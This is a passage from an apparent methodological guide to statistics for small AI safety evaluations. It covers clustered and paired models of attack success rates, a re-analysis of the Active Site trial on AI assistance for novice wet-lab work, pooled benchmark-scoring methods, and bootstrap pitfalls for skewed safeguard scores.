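All of this assumes that the results within each group are independent. They are not when several questions concern the same passage of text, or several attacks use the same scenario. The clustered version of the Bayesian model gives every cluster *t* its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ))

The clusters are nearly alike when *d* is large, but as *d* gets smaller, some become very easy and others very hard. The correlation between two results in the same cluster is 1/(*d* + 1). The paper's prior for *d* has a mean of 1. When *d* is 1, the correlation is one half, and ten attempts in one cluster give about as much information on the overall rate as 1.8 independent attempts.

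To fit the model, the analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from their priors, weights each pair by how likely it makes the observed counts, and resamples the pairs in proportion to those weights. In the simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. The standard correction for clustering, which enlarges the normal-theory standard error, was not enough in small samples. Analysis of a red-team campaign also needs to account for clustering when one attacker makes many attempts, and a model of several different tasks needs another layer.

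Pairing can make a comparison more precise. If an evaluator runs the same attack with a safeguard off and then on, the attack's difficulty affects both results and largely cancels out. The paper's paired model estimates the two success rates together with the correlation between them. Its prior favours positive correlation because a question that is hard for one AI model tends to be hard for the other.

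There is a simpler calculation if the only question is which rate is higher. An attack that succeeds both times, or fails both times, gives no information about the direction of the effect. Let *a* be the number of attacks that succeed only with the safeguard off, and *b* the number that succeed only with it on. With a uniform prior on the four possible combinations of results, the probability that the safeguard lowers the attack success rate is

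Pr(*q* > ½), where *q* ~ Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *b*)

Here *q* is the share of changed results that are improvements. One minus this probability is the p-value from the mid-P version of the sign test, which Phipps recommends over the ordinary version for small samples of pairs.

Suppose 8 of 12 attacks succeed with the safeguard off and 4 of the same 12 succeed with it on. If the safeguard stops four attacks and no attack succeeds only with it on, the probability that it helps is 97%. If it stops six but two others succeed only with it on, the probability is 91%. Treating the results as two separate groups gives 94% in both cases because the totals are identical. If an evaluator publishes only those totals, readers can't tell which case occurred.

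## Pool several small tasks without hiding the main result

Many small evaluations test several tasks, and the most important one may have the fewest successes. An analyst can calculate a probability for each task separately, which leaves every estimate noisy, or add all the successes together, which treats the tasks as identical. A pooled (or hierarchical) model is a compromise. It gives each task its own effect but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, so each task's estimate also depends on the results of the others.

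Pooling similar tasks makes the estimates more precise. But the pooled estimate for the main outcome can point in the opposite direction from the result for that outcome alone, as it did in the laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site.

### How a pooled model works

When the same people attempt several tasks, a typical pooled model is

log-odds that person *i* succeeds at task *j* = αⱼ + βⱼ*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

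βⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Here αⱼ is how easy task *j* is, *u*ᵢ is how skilled person *i* is, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it. The effect of AI on task *j* is βⱼ. The second line pools the tasks by assuming that these effects vary around a shared average, μ, with standard deviation τ. The analyst puts priors on μ and τ and estimates all the parameters together.

The result is easiest to see when μ and τ are known. If a task's own data give an effect with standard error *s*, the pooled estimate is approximately

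*k* × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − *k*) × μ, where *k* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Pooling moves noisy estimates further towards the average than precise ones. Suppose μ and τ are both 0.3, and one task shows an effect of 1.0. If its standard error is 0.6, *k* is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.44. If the standard error is 0.15, *k* is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 0.86.

The estimates depend heavily on τ, which measures how much the true effects differ between tasks. If τ is zero, every task gets the same effect, and if it is very large, the tasks hardly influence one another's estimates. τ has to be estimated from the data, but a handful of small tasks contains little information about it.

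### The main result of the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main outcome, registered before the participants started, was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

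Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided P value from Fisher's exact test was 0.759.

With a uniform prior on each group's success rate, the Beta calculation gives about a 37% probability that AI raised the completion rate. The probability of net benefit for safety is therefore about 63%, before counting legitimate uses. Neither number is strong evidence. One more success in the AI group would have raised the probability that AI increased completion to about 50%, and two more would have raised it to 61%.

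The trial was large for its field but too small for an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The 77 forecasters and biology experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected higher success rates than the trial found. Their median predictions for these rates were 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

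The trial would have needed roughly 315 people per group, about four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A trial that large would be hard to arrange. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and whose staff helped run the trial, the existing one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

### What the pooled model added

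Because so few people succeeded, the researchers fitted several more models to the results of all five tasks. They had not planned this post-hoc analysis before seeing the data. They preferred a model with the structure given above, which pools both task difficulty and the effect of AI. For completion of the three core tasks, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and a 77.8% probability that AI helped. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, with new participants, the risk ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) and the probability that AI would help was 85.5%.

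The probability that AI raised completion of the core tasks is 37% from the completion counts and 78% from the pooled model. The individual tasks show where the difference comes from. The last column below is only illustrative, because it uses the simplified formula, with τ set at 0.3, and ignores that the same people attempted every task.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Probability that AI helped, from these counts alone | Observed odds ratio | Odds ratio after simple pooling |
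|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 74% | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 96% | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 32% | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 86% | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 79% | 1.65 | 1.44 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people with AI did better. Cell culture has the most precise result and one of the largest effects, so it raises the shared average the most. Cloning is the only task where people with AI did worse, and pooling moves its odds ratio from 0.82 to 1.17. In this simple version, pooling raises the probability that AI helps with cloning from 32% to 70%, even though the cloning data are the same.

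The researchers then used their model to simulate each participant's result on each task, and calculated a completion rate for the core tasks from those simulations. If AI appears to help with all three core tasks, the simulated completion rate will usually be higher with AI, whatever the actual completion counts were.

The task totals also leave out a difference between the groups. Of the 14 people with AI who produced the virus, only 4 also succeeded at the other two core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9 without AI. The model has a skill term for each person, so it allows for some people succeeding at everything. But it has no term for an effect of AI on how often the same person succeeds at several tasks, so it treats most of this difference as noise. That may well be right, since a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Still,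 the main outcome measured whether the same person succeeded at all three core tasks.

Hong and colleagues also report probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further through a task. They fitted a separate model to each of the four tasks after micropipetting, with no pooling between them. They divided each task into steps and estimated how much AI multiplied the odds of getting past a given step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but these comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Each model also assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step of a task. This is doubtful for cloning, where the AI group was ahead until the last step and then fell behind. The results are decent evidence that AI helped people get started and make progress, but they don't establish whether it helped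 them finish.

### When the borrowing is sound

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect AI to help more with one task than with another. If the analyst has such a reason, the model should include it.

It is debatable whether the five tasks meet this condition. Transcripts showed that participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the AI models, but that the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. Someone who knew this would not raise the estimate for cloning much because of success at cell culture. On the other hand, the researchers assumed in their planning that AI would help most with cloning, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. The poor cloning result is easier to explain once it is known, which is a reason not to exclude cloning from the pool after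 the fact.

The five observed effects don't settle the matter either. They vary no more than they would by chance if AI had the same effect on every task, which mildly favours pooling. But with so few effects, all imprecise, they are also compatible with a τ of about 0.8. The simple formula would then leave the odds ratio for cloning at 0.92, still below 1.

Hong and colleagues compared their models by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. Accounting for each participant's skill improved the score by about 54 points, and pooling the tasks improved it by only 1.8 more. They give no standard error for the 1.8-point difference. Participants clearly differed in skill, but the trial provides very little evidence on whether pooled effects predict better than separate ones. The researchers report that the other models gave broadly consistent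 pooled estimates, although the estimates for individual tasks differed.

The tasks also need to provide separate evidence, and these overlapped. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the AI group had more people who could try. The risk ratio for virus production is 1.54 among all participants, but only about 1.23 among those who had passed cell culture. The second figure is only a rough guide because it no longer compares randomly assigned groups. Part of the apparent benefit in virus production therefore repeats the cell culture result. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and the tasks became available at different times, so the researchers warn against reading the individual results as effects of AI alone.

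The pooled model seems reasonable as a secondary analysis. It uses far more data than nine completions, and ignoring the higher success rates on four of the five tasks would be odd. But the increase from 37% to 78% depends on how similar the tasks are assumed to be, and the trial could hardly test that assumption, so the 78% should not replace the main result.

### A fair summary, and what readers took from the trial

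A fair summary starts with the registered outcome and gives both probabilities:

Four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result does not show that AI helped, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate. The completion counts alone give a 37% probability that AI raised the rate. The researchers later added a pooled model that also uses the results of the individual tasks, and it gives 78%.

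It should then mention cell culture, where people with AI had their largest advantage over the control group, 69% against 55% (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so even this result is only suggestive.

Published accounts have usually given only part of this. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models "provided no significant uplift" and that four people with AI finished, one fewer than in the control group. That is accurate, but readers could easily conclude that AI made no difference. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, criticise the same inference in replication studies, where researchers have counted a replication as successful because neither the original result nor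 the new one was significant.

Other accounts attached the pooled numbers to the wrong outcome. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post, describes a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the pooled estimate of 1.42 is for success at a typical new task. Active Site's own summary gives the completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a best estimate of the uplift of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the pooled model's interval, and the interval for the two completion rates is much wider. The raw interval for the core tasks and the pooled interval for a new task are also easier to confuse because both have an upper limit of 2.62.

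Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability of a very large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028, and asked again after the forecasters had learned the main result. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This cautious reaction seems about right for such an imprecise result.

METR cautions that the trial measured a model's ability combined with novices' ability to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to the models. People with more practice might gain more, and a probability calculated from this trial doesn't account for that possibility, whatever statistical model is used. The trial also tested AI models from mid-2025, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

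### HiBayES and pooled benchmark scores

Pooled models are also useful for scoring AI systems directly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that the UK AI Security Institute released for this purpose. The package models success rates at several levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains, and uses the estimates at each level to inform those at the others.

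Their first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The pooled model estimated its scores at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the plain averages, because thousands of questions leave little noise for pooling to remove. Pooling changed the overall score much more. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions, while the pooled model put overall performance midway between the two domains. Both answers are valid, but the first weights every question equally and the second weights every domain equally, so the analyst has to decide which is the target quantity.

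In the second example, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, and ordinary t-tests gave the same result. The third example used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On a given task, the agents mostly succeeded every time or failed every time, and a model that gave each task its own success probability fitted this pattern much better than one that did not. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but improved o1's results only on easy and medium tasks, not on hard ones.

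Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But even their "low data" example has 11,650 observations in total, so the paper does not show how well the method works for a trial of about ten people. Two of the method's default choices would need attention in a trial that small.

The first is the prior on how much the domains differ. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior sets the expected standard deviation at around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, but the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart. The thousands of answers in that example easily outweighed the prior, but the data from a small trial could not. If an analyst assumed that the effects of AI in the Active Site trial varied just as little across tasks, with τ at 0.1, the simple formula would raise the odds ratio for cloning from 0.82 to 1.36, almost the same as for every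 other task.

The second is the paper's rule for comparing two systems, which treats them as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one system succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and another in 3 of 5. With uniform priors, their intervals run from about 40% to 60% and from 22% to 88%, so they would count as equivalent, even though the second system could easily be 30 points better or 20 points worse. It would be safer to calculate the probability that the difference is smaller than some amount that matters.

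### Fixed questions and a wider population

An evaluator also has to decide whether the result should apply only to the tasks in the test or also to similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, separates these two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

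The difference is large when there are few questions. Let a test have *n* questions with *K* attempts at each, and let *p* be the true success rate on a question. The squared standard errors of the average score are

fixed questions: average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*nK*)

wider population: the same amount + (variance of *p* between questions) / *n*

If an evaluation makes ten attempts at each of ten attack scenarios, and attacks succeed 90% of the time in five scenarios and 10% of the time in the other five, the average attack success rate is 50%. Its standard error is 3 percentage points if only these ten scenarios matter, but 13 points if they are a sample from a wider population. Making 1,000 attempts at each scenario would cut the first standard error to 0.3 points but leave the second at about 13, which only adding scenarios would reduce.

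Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with a pooled model that gives each question its own difficulty. *New Report*, NIST's overview of the work, explains that the usual standard error treats the questions as a random sample, which makes intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the fixed set of questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider population of questions, but the pooled model gave similar scores with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population. The narrower intervals require more assumptions about the questions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

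The pooled model can also distinguish hard questions from inconsistent answers. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. They tended to get each table puzzle consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy puzzle varied more. A safety evaluator could use the same breakdown to decide whether to spend money on new scenarios or repeated attempts.

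None of these models can make the tasks representative. The 85.5% in the Active Site trial refers to new participants attempting a new "typical" task. But the researchers chose the five tasks to represent one workflow, so it is unclear what population a sixth task would come from. Even the risk ratio of 1.42 depends on how hard that task is. With an odds ratio of 1.39, the success rate rises by about 7% of its original value if 78% of people succeed without AI, and by about 35% if 7% do.

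## Calculate it for skewed scores with a dominant case

Unlike a single success, a single score can outweigh all the others. In the invented safeguard's twelve scenarios, eleven scores lie between −2 and 2 and the other is 40. Familiar methods give probabilities of net benefit from 19% to 90%, depending on how they treat the 40. A few quick checks show in advance whether the choice of method will matter this much.

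### Checks to run first

The simplest check is to plot one dot per case. Here the plot would show eleven dots bunched around zero and one far to the right, which readers couldn't infer from the mean and standard error.

The next check is the largest case's share of the total. The twelve scores add up to 36, and the largest is 40, which is 111% of the total. The share is above 100% because the other eleven scores add up to −4. This ratio is unstable when gains and losses nearly cancel, so it helps to calculate the share with absolute values too. The absolute values add up to 52, and 40 is 77% of that.

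The analyst should then recalculate the result with each case left out in turn. Leaving out any one of the eleven ordinary scores keeps the mean between 3.1 and 3.5 and the bell-curve probability of net benefit between 79% and 82%. Leaving out the 40 lowers the mean to −0.36 and the probability to 19%.

A related check finds the smallest number of cases whose removal reverses the conclusion. For a plain average, this means removing the highest scores one at a time until the mean changes sign. In the twelve scenarios, one removal is enough. More complicated analyses need a shortcut, because testing every possible set of four removals from 400 cases would take 33 years at one second per set. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) provide one that estimates each case's influence from a single analysis. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, they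 found that removing one household out of about 16,500 changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower average profits.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied this check to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users vote for the better of two AI models' answers to the same prompt, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, they had to drop 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model.

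The leaderboard result is less alarming than it sounds, because close scores are easier to reverse. Removing two votes changed the order mainly because the top two models were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues used a shortcut to choose which votes to remove, then recalculated the ranking without them. The reversals they report are therefore certain, but the shortcut can miss others.

A reversal doesn't require an outlier either. If 10,000 scores follow a perfect bell curve with a mean one-twentieth of their standard deviation, the mean is five standard errors above zero. Most analysts would call that overwhelming evidence, yet removing the top 2.1% of scores makes the mean negative. Broderick and colleagues explain that this sensitivity depends on how large the effect is relative to the spread of the scores. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but doesn't change that ratio.

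In a small test, the number of removals needed to reverse the result is therefore a weak clue by itself. The safeguard's result reverses after one removal, but twelve bell-shaped scores with the same mean and standard error would reverse after only two. The change in the probability of net benefit is more informative. Removing the highest score lowers it from 80% to 19% in the real data, but would lower it only to about 64% in the bell-shaped scores.

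Once the checks reveal a dominant case, the evaluator should rerun the scenario, check the units and ask a second grader to score it without seeing the first score. If the 40 is a mistake, correcting it removes the problem; otherwise it stays in the analysis. Broderick and colleagues also advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less applicable to populations that differ from the sample.

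### The t-distribution

In the standard calculation, the analyst divides the mean by its standard error, 3.0 / 3.38 = 0.887, and looks up the probability that a draw from a t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of cases) falls below that value. That probability is 80%. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.2 standard errors, or −4.4 to 10.4.

The 80% probability comes mostly from one score being large and positive. When one score *M* is far larger than the others, the mean of *n* scores and its standard error are both about *M*/*n*. Their ratio is then about 1 however large *M* is, which is why even a score of 4,000 raised the probability to only 83%.

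The 95% interval is also likely to contain the true mean much less than 95% of the time. If the twelve scores represented the whole population perfectly, one scenario in twelve would score 40 and the true mean would be 3.0. About 35% of random samples of twelve would then contain no 40, and their intervals would run from roughly −1.2 to 0.5, missing the true mean. The interval would therefore contain the true mean only about 65% of the time. In the samples where it misses, the analyst would typically report a probability of net benefit below 20% for a safeguard that is well worth having.

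### The ordinary and the Bayesian bootstrap

The bootstrap may seem a good remedy because it does not assume a bell curve. The ordinary version estimates the probability of net benefit as the share of resamples with a positive mean.

The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, gives the scores random weights instead. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, describes a simple way to produce them: draw twelve numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide each by their sum. Each set of weights stands for one possible population, in which the twelve values occur in those proportions. This code runs both versions:

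```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
scores = np.array([-2, -2, -1, -1, -1, -1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 40])
ordinary = rng.choice(scores, size=(100000, 12)).mean(axis=1)
w = rng.exponential(size=(100000, 12))
bayesian = (w * scores).sum(axis=1) / w.sum(axis=1)
print((ordinary > 0).mean(), (bayesian > 0).mean())
```

It prints about 0.69 and 0.90. The middle 95% of the means runs from about −0.9 to 10.0 for the ordinary bootstrap and from −0.5 to 11.1 for the Bayesian one.

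The 69% is mostly an artefact of resampling. The probability that a resample contains the 40 at least once is

1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 65%

Any resample that includes the 40 has a positive mean, because even eleven scores of −2 would subtract only 22. Resamples without the 40 have a positive mean about one time in eight, which adds the other four percentage points. The answer would still be 69% if the 40 were 4,000. When one positive case can outweigh all the others in a resample, the bootstrap share is at least the chance of drawing that case at least once, which is 67% for five cases, 65% for twelve and 63% for a thousand.

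A histogram of the resampled means shows the problem. It has separate humps near −0.4, 3.0, 6.4 and 9.7, for resamples that contain the 40 zero, one, two and three times. The gaps between the humps exist only because a resample must include the 40 a whole number of times, so they are no reason to think that a true average of 4.7 is much less likely than 3.0 or 6.4 for the safeguard.

The Bayesian bootstrap has no such gaps, because the weight on the score of 40 varies smoothly. That weight averages one-twelfth and exceeds the break-even share of 0.9% in about nine draws out of ten, which is why the probability of net benefit is 90%. But this version has the opposite flaw, because it never sets the weight to zero. If the score were 4,000 instead of 40, the break-even share would be tiny and the probability would rise to 99.9% because of one scenario.

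Hjort defends reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior distribution, but his argument is for large samples. He shows that the ordinary and Bayesian bootstraps have nearly the same centre and spread, but the Bayesian one is about twice as skewed. With these twelve scores, the choice between them changes the probability of net benefit by 21 percentage points.

The Bayesian bootstrap is still useful for checking a conventional result. Andrews and Shapiro (2025), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, recommend comparing the bootstrap distribution with the bell curve implied by the point estimate and standard error. They measure the mismatch by adding the largest amount by which the bootstrap's cumulative probability exceeds the bell curve's to the largest amount by which it falls below. If the total is small, the analyst reports the estimate and standard error,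 and otherwise shows the whole bootstrap distribution. The total ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For the twelve scenarios it is about 0.25, which is large enough that a mean and standard error would be a poor summary.

However, Andrews and Shapiro justify using the Bayesian bootstrap as a stand-in posterior only when the sample is large or the analyst has a particular, nearly uninformative prior. Twelve cases are not a large sample, and the prior is hard to accept because the resulting posterior gives values outside the sample practically no chance of occurring.

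### Large cases that the sample missed

If a kind of disaster occurs in one scenario in twenty, 54% of random sets of twelve scenarios will not include it. Neither bootstrap can account for a disaster missing from the sample, because both use only the observed values. This helps explain why the bootstrap intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* contained the true success rate too rarely in small tests.

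The missing cases could be bad ones. Suppose the safeguard occasionally locks users out during an emergency, and such a scenario would score −40. Adding one to the twelve lowers the probability of net benefit from 90% to about 45% under the Bayesian bootstrap, and from 80% to 47% under the t-distribution. The original data give no reason to think this thirteenth scenario implausible. An evaluator who can imagine a realistic disaster like this should test for it directly, since resampling can't produce a case that isn't in the data.

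With extremely skewed data, the ordinary bootstrap for the mean can fail however large the sample is. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, studied spending on eBay by groups of 1 to 30 million users. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000 in a week, but they accounted for 20% of all spending. In about two-thirds of the groups, the fitted model for the largest amounts implied an infinite variance, which makes the ordinary bootstrap fail.

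### Evidence from medical costs

Health economists have long faced the same difficulty, because a few patients with complications can account for much of a trial's spending. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) examined 97 papers on the subject in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*. They recommend simple methods based on the bell curve only when each group has at least several hundred patients, and possibly thousands. A simulation study by Briggs and colleagues (2005), summarised in the review's appendix, found that markedly skewed costs need roughly 200 to 500 patients, rather than the usual rule of thumb of 30, before the sample mean approximately follows a bell curve.

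Nixon, Wonderling and Grieve (2010), in *Non-parametric methods for cost-effectiveness analysis*, are more optimistic. In their simulations of net benefit, both the bell-curve method and the bootstrap estimated standard errors accurately in samples larger than 50, even when costs were highly skewed. The bell-curve method was slightly more accurate in small, highly skewed samples. But Chen and Zhou (2006), also summarised in the appendix, found that bootstrap intervals for differences between skewed groups of 5 to 50 contained the true difference far too rarely.

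These findings are compatible because a standard error can be right on average but much too small in samples that miss the large cases. The mean is also too low in those samples, so the interval is too narrow and centered too low. The appendix also notes that the simulated costs in the more optimistic study may have been less extreme than real ones.

For AI safety, the evidence suggests that the bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of a small skewed sample and does no better than the t-distribution. The scoring scale also seems to matter, since Nixon and colleagues found that both methods worked well in small samples with little skew. If graders score every scenario from 0 to 10, no case can be 20 times the size of the others, and the standard calculation is much safer. But a capped scale also hides the difference between a nuisance and a disaster.

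O'Hagan and Stevens (2003), in *Assessing and Comparing Costs*, draw the stronger conclusion that analysts should model the skewness explicitly and include any relevant prior information. Their example included a trial group of only 26 patients. The advice makes sense in principle, but a sample that small can seldom show which model is right.

### Models for rare, large effects

A two-part model separates how often something happens from how large it is. In cost studies, the first part is usually the chance that a patient has any costs, and the second is the average cost among those who do. For a safeguard, a more useful split is between scenarios with a major harm to prevent and ordinary ones:

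Δ = *f* × *L* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *f* is the share of scenarios in which the safeguard prevents a major harm, *L* is the average net benefit in those scenarios, and *m* is the average net benefit in all the others. The analyst estimates *m* from the eleven ordinary scores with a t-distribution and *f* from the count of one in twelve with a Beta distribution. The analyst must largely assume *L* because there is only one example. The analyst then draws *f* and *m* from their distributions many times, and the share of draws in which Δ is positive is the probability of net benefit.

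With *L* fixed at 40 and a uniform prior on *f*, the share of scenarios involving a major harm, the probability of net benefit is 99%. But that prior implies an average share of one half, which is far too high for most safeguards. If earlier evidence worth about 100 scenarios puts the share at around 1%, the probability falls to about 70%. If major harms also average 20 instead of 40, it falls to about 50%. The value of 40 remains uncertain, but the model replaces an obscure choice between bootstraps with questions that people can investigate, such as how often major harms occur and how bad they are.

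A log-normal model assumes that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. It cannot handle zeros or negative numbers, which rules out eight of the twelve scores, so it could only describe a component such as the harm avoided. The mean under this model is

exp(μ + σ²/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. Raising σ from 1.5 to 2 multiplies the mean by 2.4, and a dozen scores can hardly tell those two values apart. Checking the fit offers limited protection. Nixon and Thompson (2004), another study in the appendix, compared several skewed distributions on four sets of cost data with 43 to 335 patients. Some models fitted equally well but led to substantially different conclusions.

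Taddy and colleagues combine two methods. They use the Bayesian bootstrap for ordinary values and a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, for everything above a threshold. The average amount by which the extremes exceed the threshold is

σ / (1 − ξ)

where σ now sets the scale of the extremes and ξ sets how slowly they become rarer. If ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this average becomes five times as large, and at 1 or above it is infinite. This model can represent disasters larger than any in the sample, which neither bootstrap can do. But with their default prior, the method needs at least three cases above the threshold, and the safeguard has one. They improved their estimates by learning about ξ from 149 other eBay samples. An AI safety evaluator would need something comparable, such as a large archive of incidents scored on the same scale.

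A symmetric heavy-tailed model, such as a bell curve with fatter tails, may not help because it tends to give the 40 little weight and centre its estimate near the other eleven scores. That is sensible if the 40 is noise, but misleading if the 40 is the reason to install the safeguard.

### Medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Without the 40 and one of the −2s, the mean of the remaining ten is −0.2. Capping extreme scores is milder, but an analyst who chooses the cap after seeing the data can choose the sign of the result. The safeguard's mean is 0.5 with a cap of 10, zero with a cap of 4, and −0.17 with a cap of 2.

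All of these methods estimate a different quantity. The same Bayesian bootstrap gives a 90% probability that the true mean is above zero, but an 11% probability that the true median is above zero.

Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, argue that health policy decisions should use the ordinary mean, because only the mean shows what treating all patients would cost. The mean is also the right measure for a safeguard that will run in every scenario. Mihaylova and colleagues reject trimming for medical costs because it treats extreme values as contamination when they are real costs. Trimming makes sense if the evaluator has good reason to think extreme scores are errors. A median is fine if the question is about a typical scenario and the report names the median as the target.

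### Choosing a method, or declining to give one number

The probabilities for the twelve scenarios differ mainly because of what each method assumes about large cases:

| Method | Main assumption about large cases | Probability that the average is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| t-distribution | Scores roughly follow a bell curve | 80% |
| t-distribution without the 40 | Cases like the 40 do not occur | 19% |
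| Ordinary bootstrap | A resample of the observed scores stands in for the population | 69% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | Only the observed values occur, and each has some weight | 90% |
| Two-part model, uniform prior | About half of scenarios involve a major harm, before seeing the data | 99% |
| Two-part model, informed prior | About 1% of scenarios involve a major harm, before seeing the data | 70% |

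If leaving out any single case changes the probability by only a few percentage points, and the t-distribution and the Bayesian bootstrap roughly agree, the t-distribution is good enough, and the analyst can report its result and mention the checks. A difference of up to about ten percentage points seems tolerable for a small evaluation, although no study establishes that cutoff.

A two-part model is the best choice when one case dominates and there is outside evidence about how common and how large such cases are. The analyst should show the result for several plausible values of *f* and *L*, because the result depends mostly on them. A generalized Pareto model is worthwhile only with several large cases and good information about the tail.

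If one case dominates and no such evidence exists, the analyst should not give a single probability. This applies whenever removing one genuine case moves the probability across 50%, as it does here. Averaging the 19% and the 90% would not help, because the result would depend on which methods the analyst happened to include.

The break-even share, here about one scenario in 111, is more useful in that situation. Someone with access to incident records may be able to judge whether cases like the 40 are more common than that, even without knowing how bootstraps work. Further testing can also help, but it takes many more scenarios. If about 330 new, randomly chosen scenarios contained no other large case, the evaluator could be fairly confident that the share was below the break-even point.

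## Calculate it for a red-team campaign

In a red-team campaign, a few dozen people can make thousands of attempts in a week, but those attempts are not independent. Some attackers are much more skilled than others, some scenarios are easier to break, and an attacker who finds an idea that works will use it again. A thousand attempts may therefore provide no more information than a couple of hundred independent ones.

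### What a thousand attempts are worth

The usual correction is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number per attacker, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same attacker. If *r* is 0, one result gives no information about the other, and if *r* is 1, they always match.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one attempt has variance σ², the average of *m* independent attempts has variance σ²/*m*. For correlated attempts, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives

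(σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

so correlation has the same effect as dividing the number of attempts by the expression in brackets.

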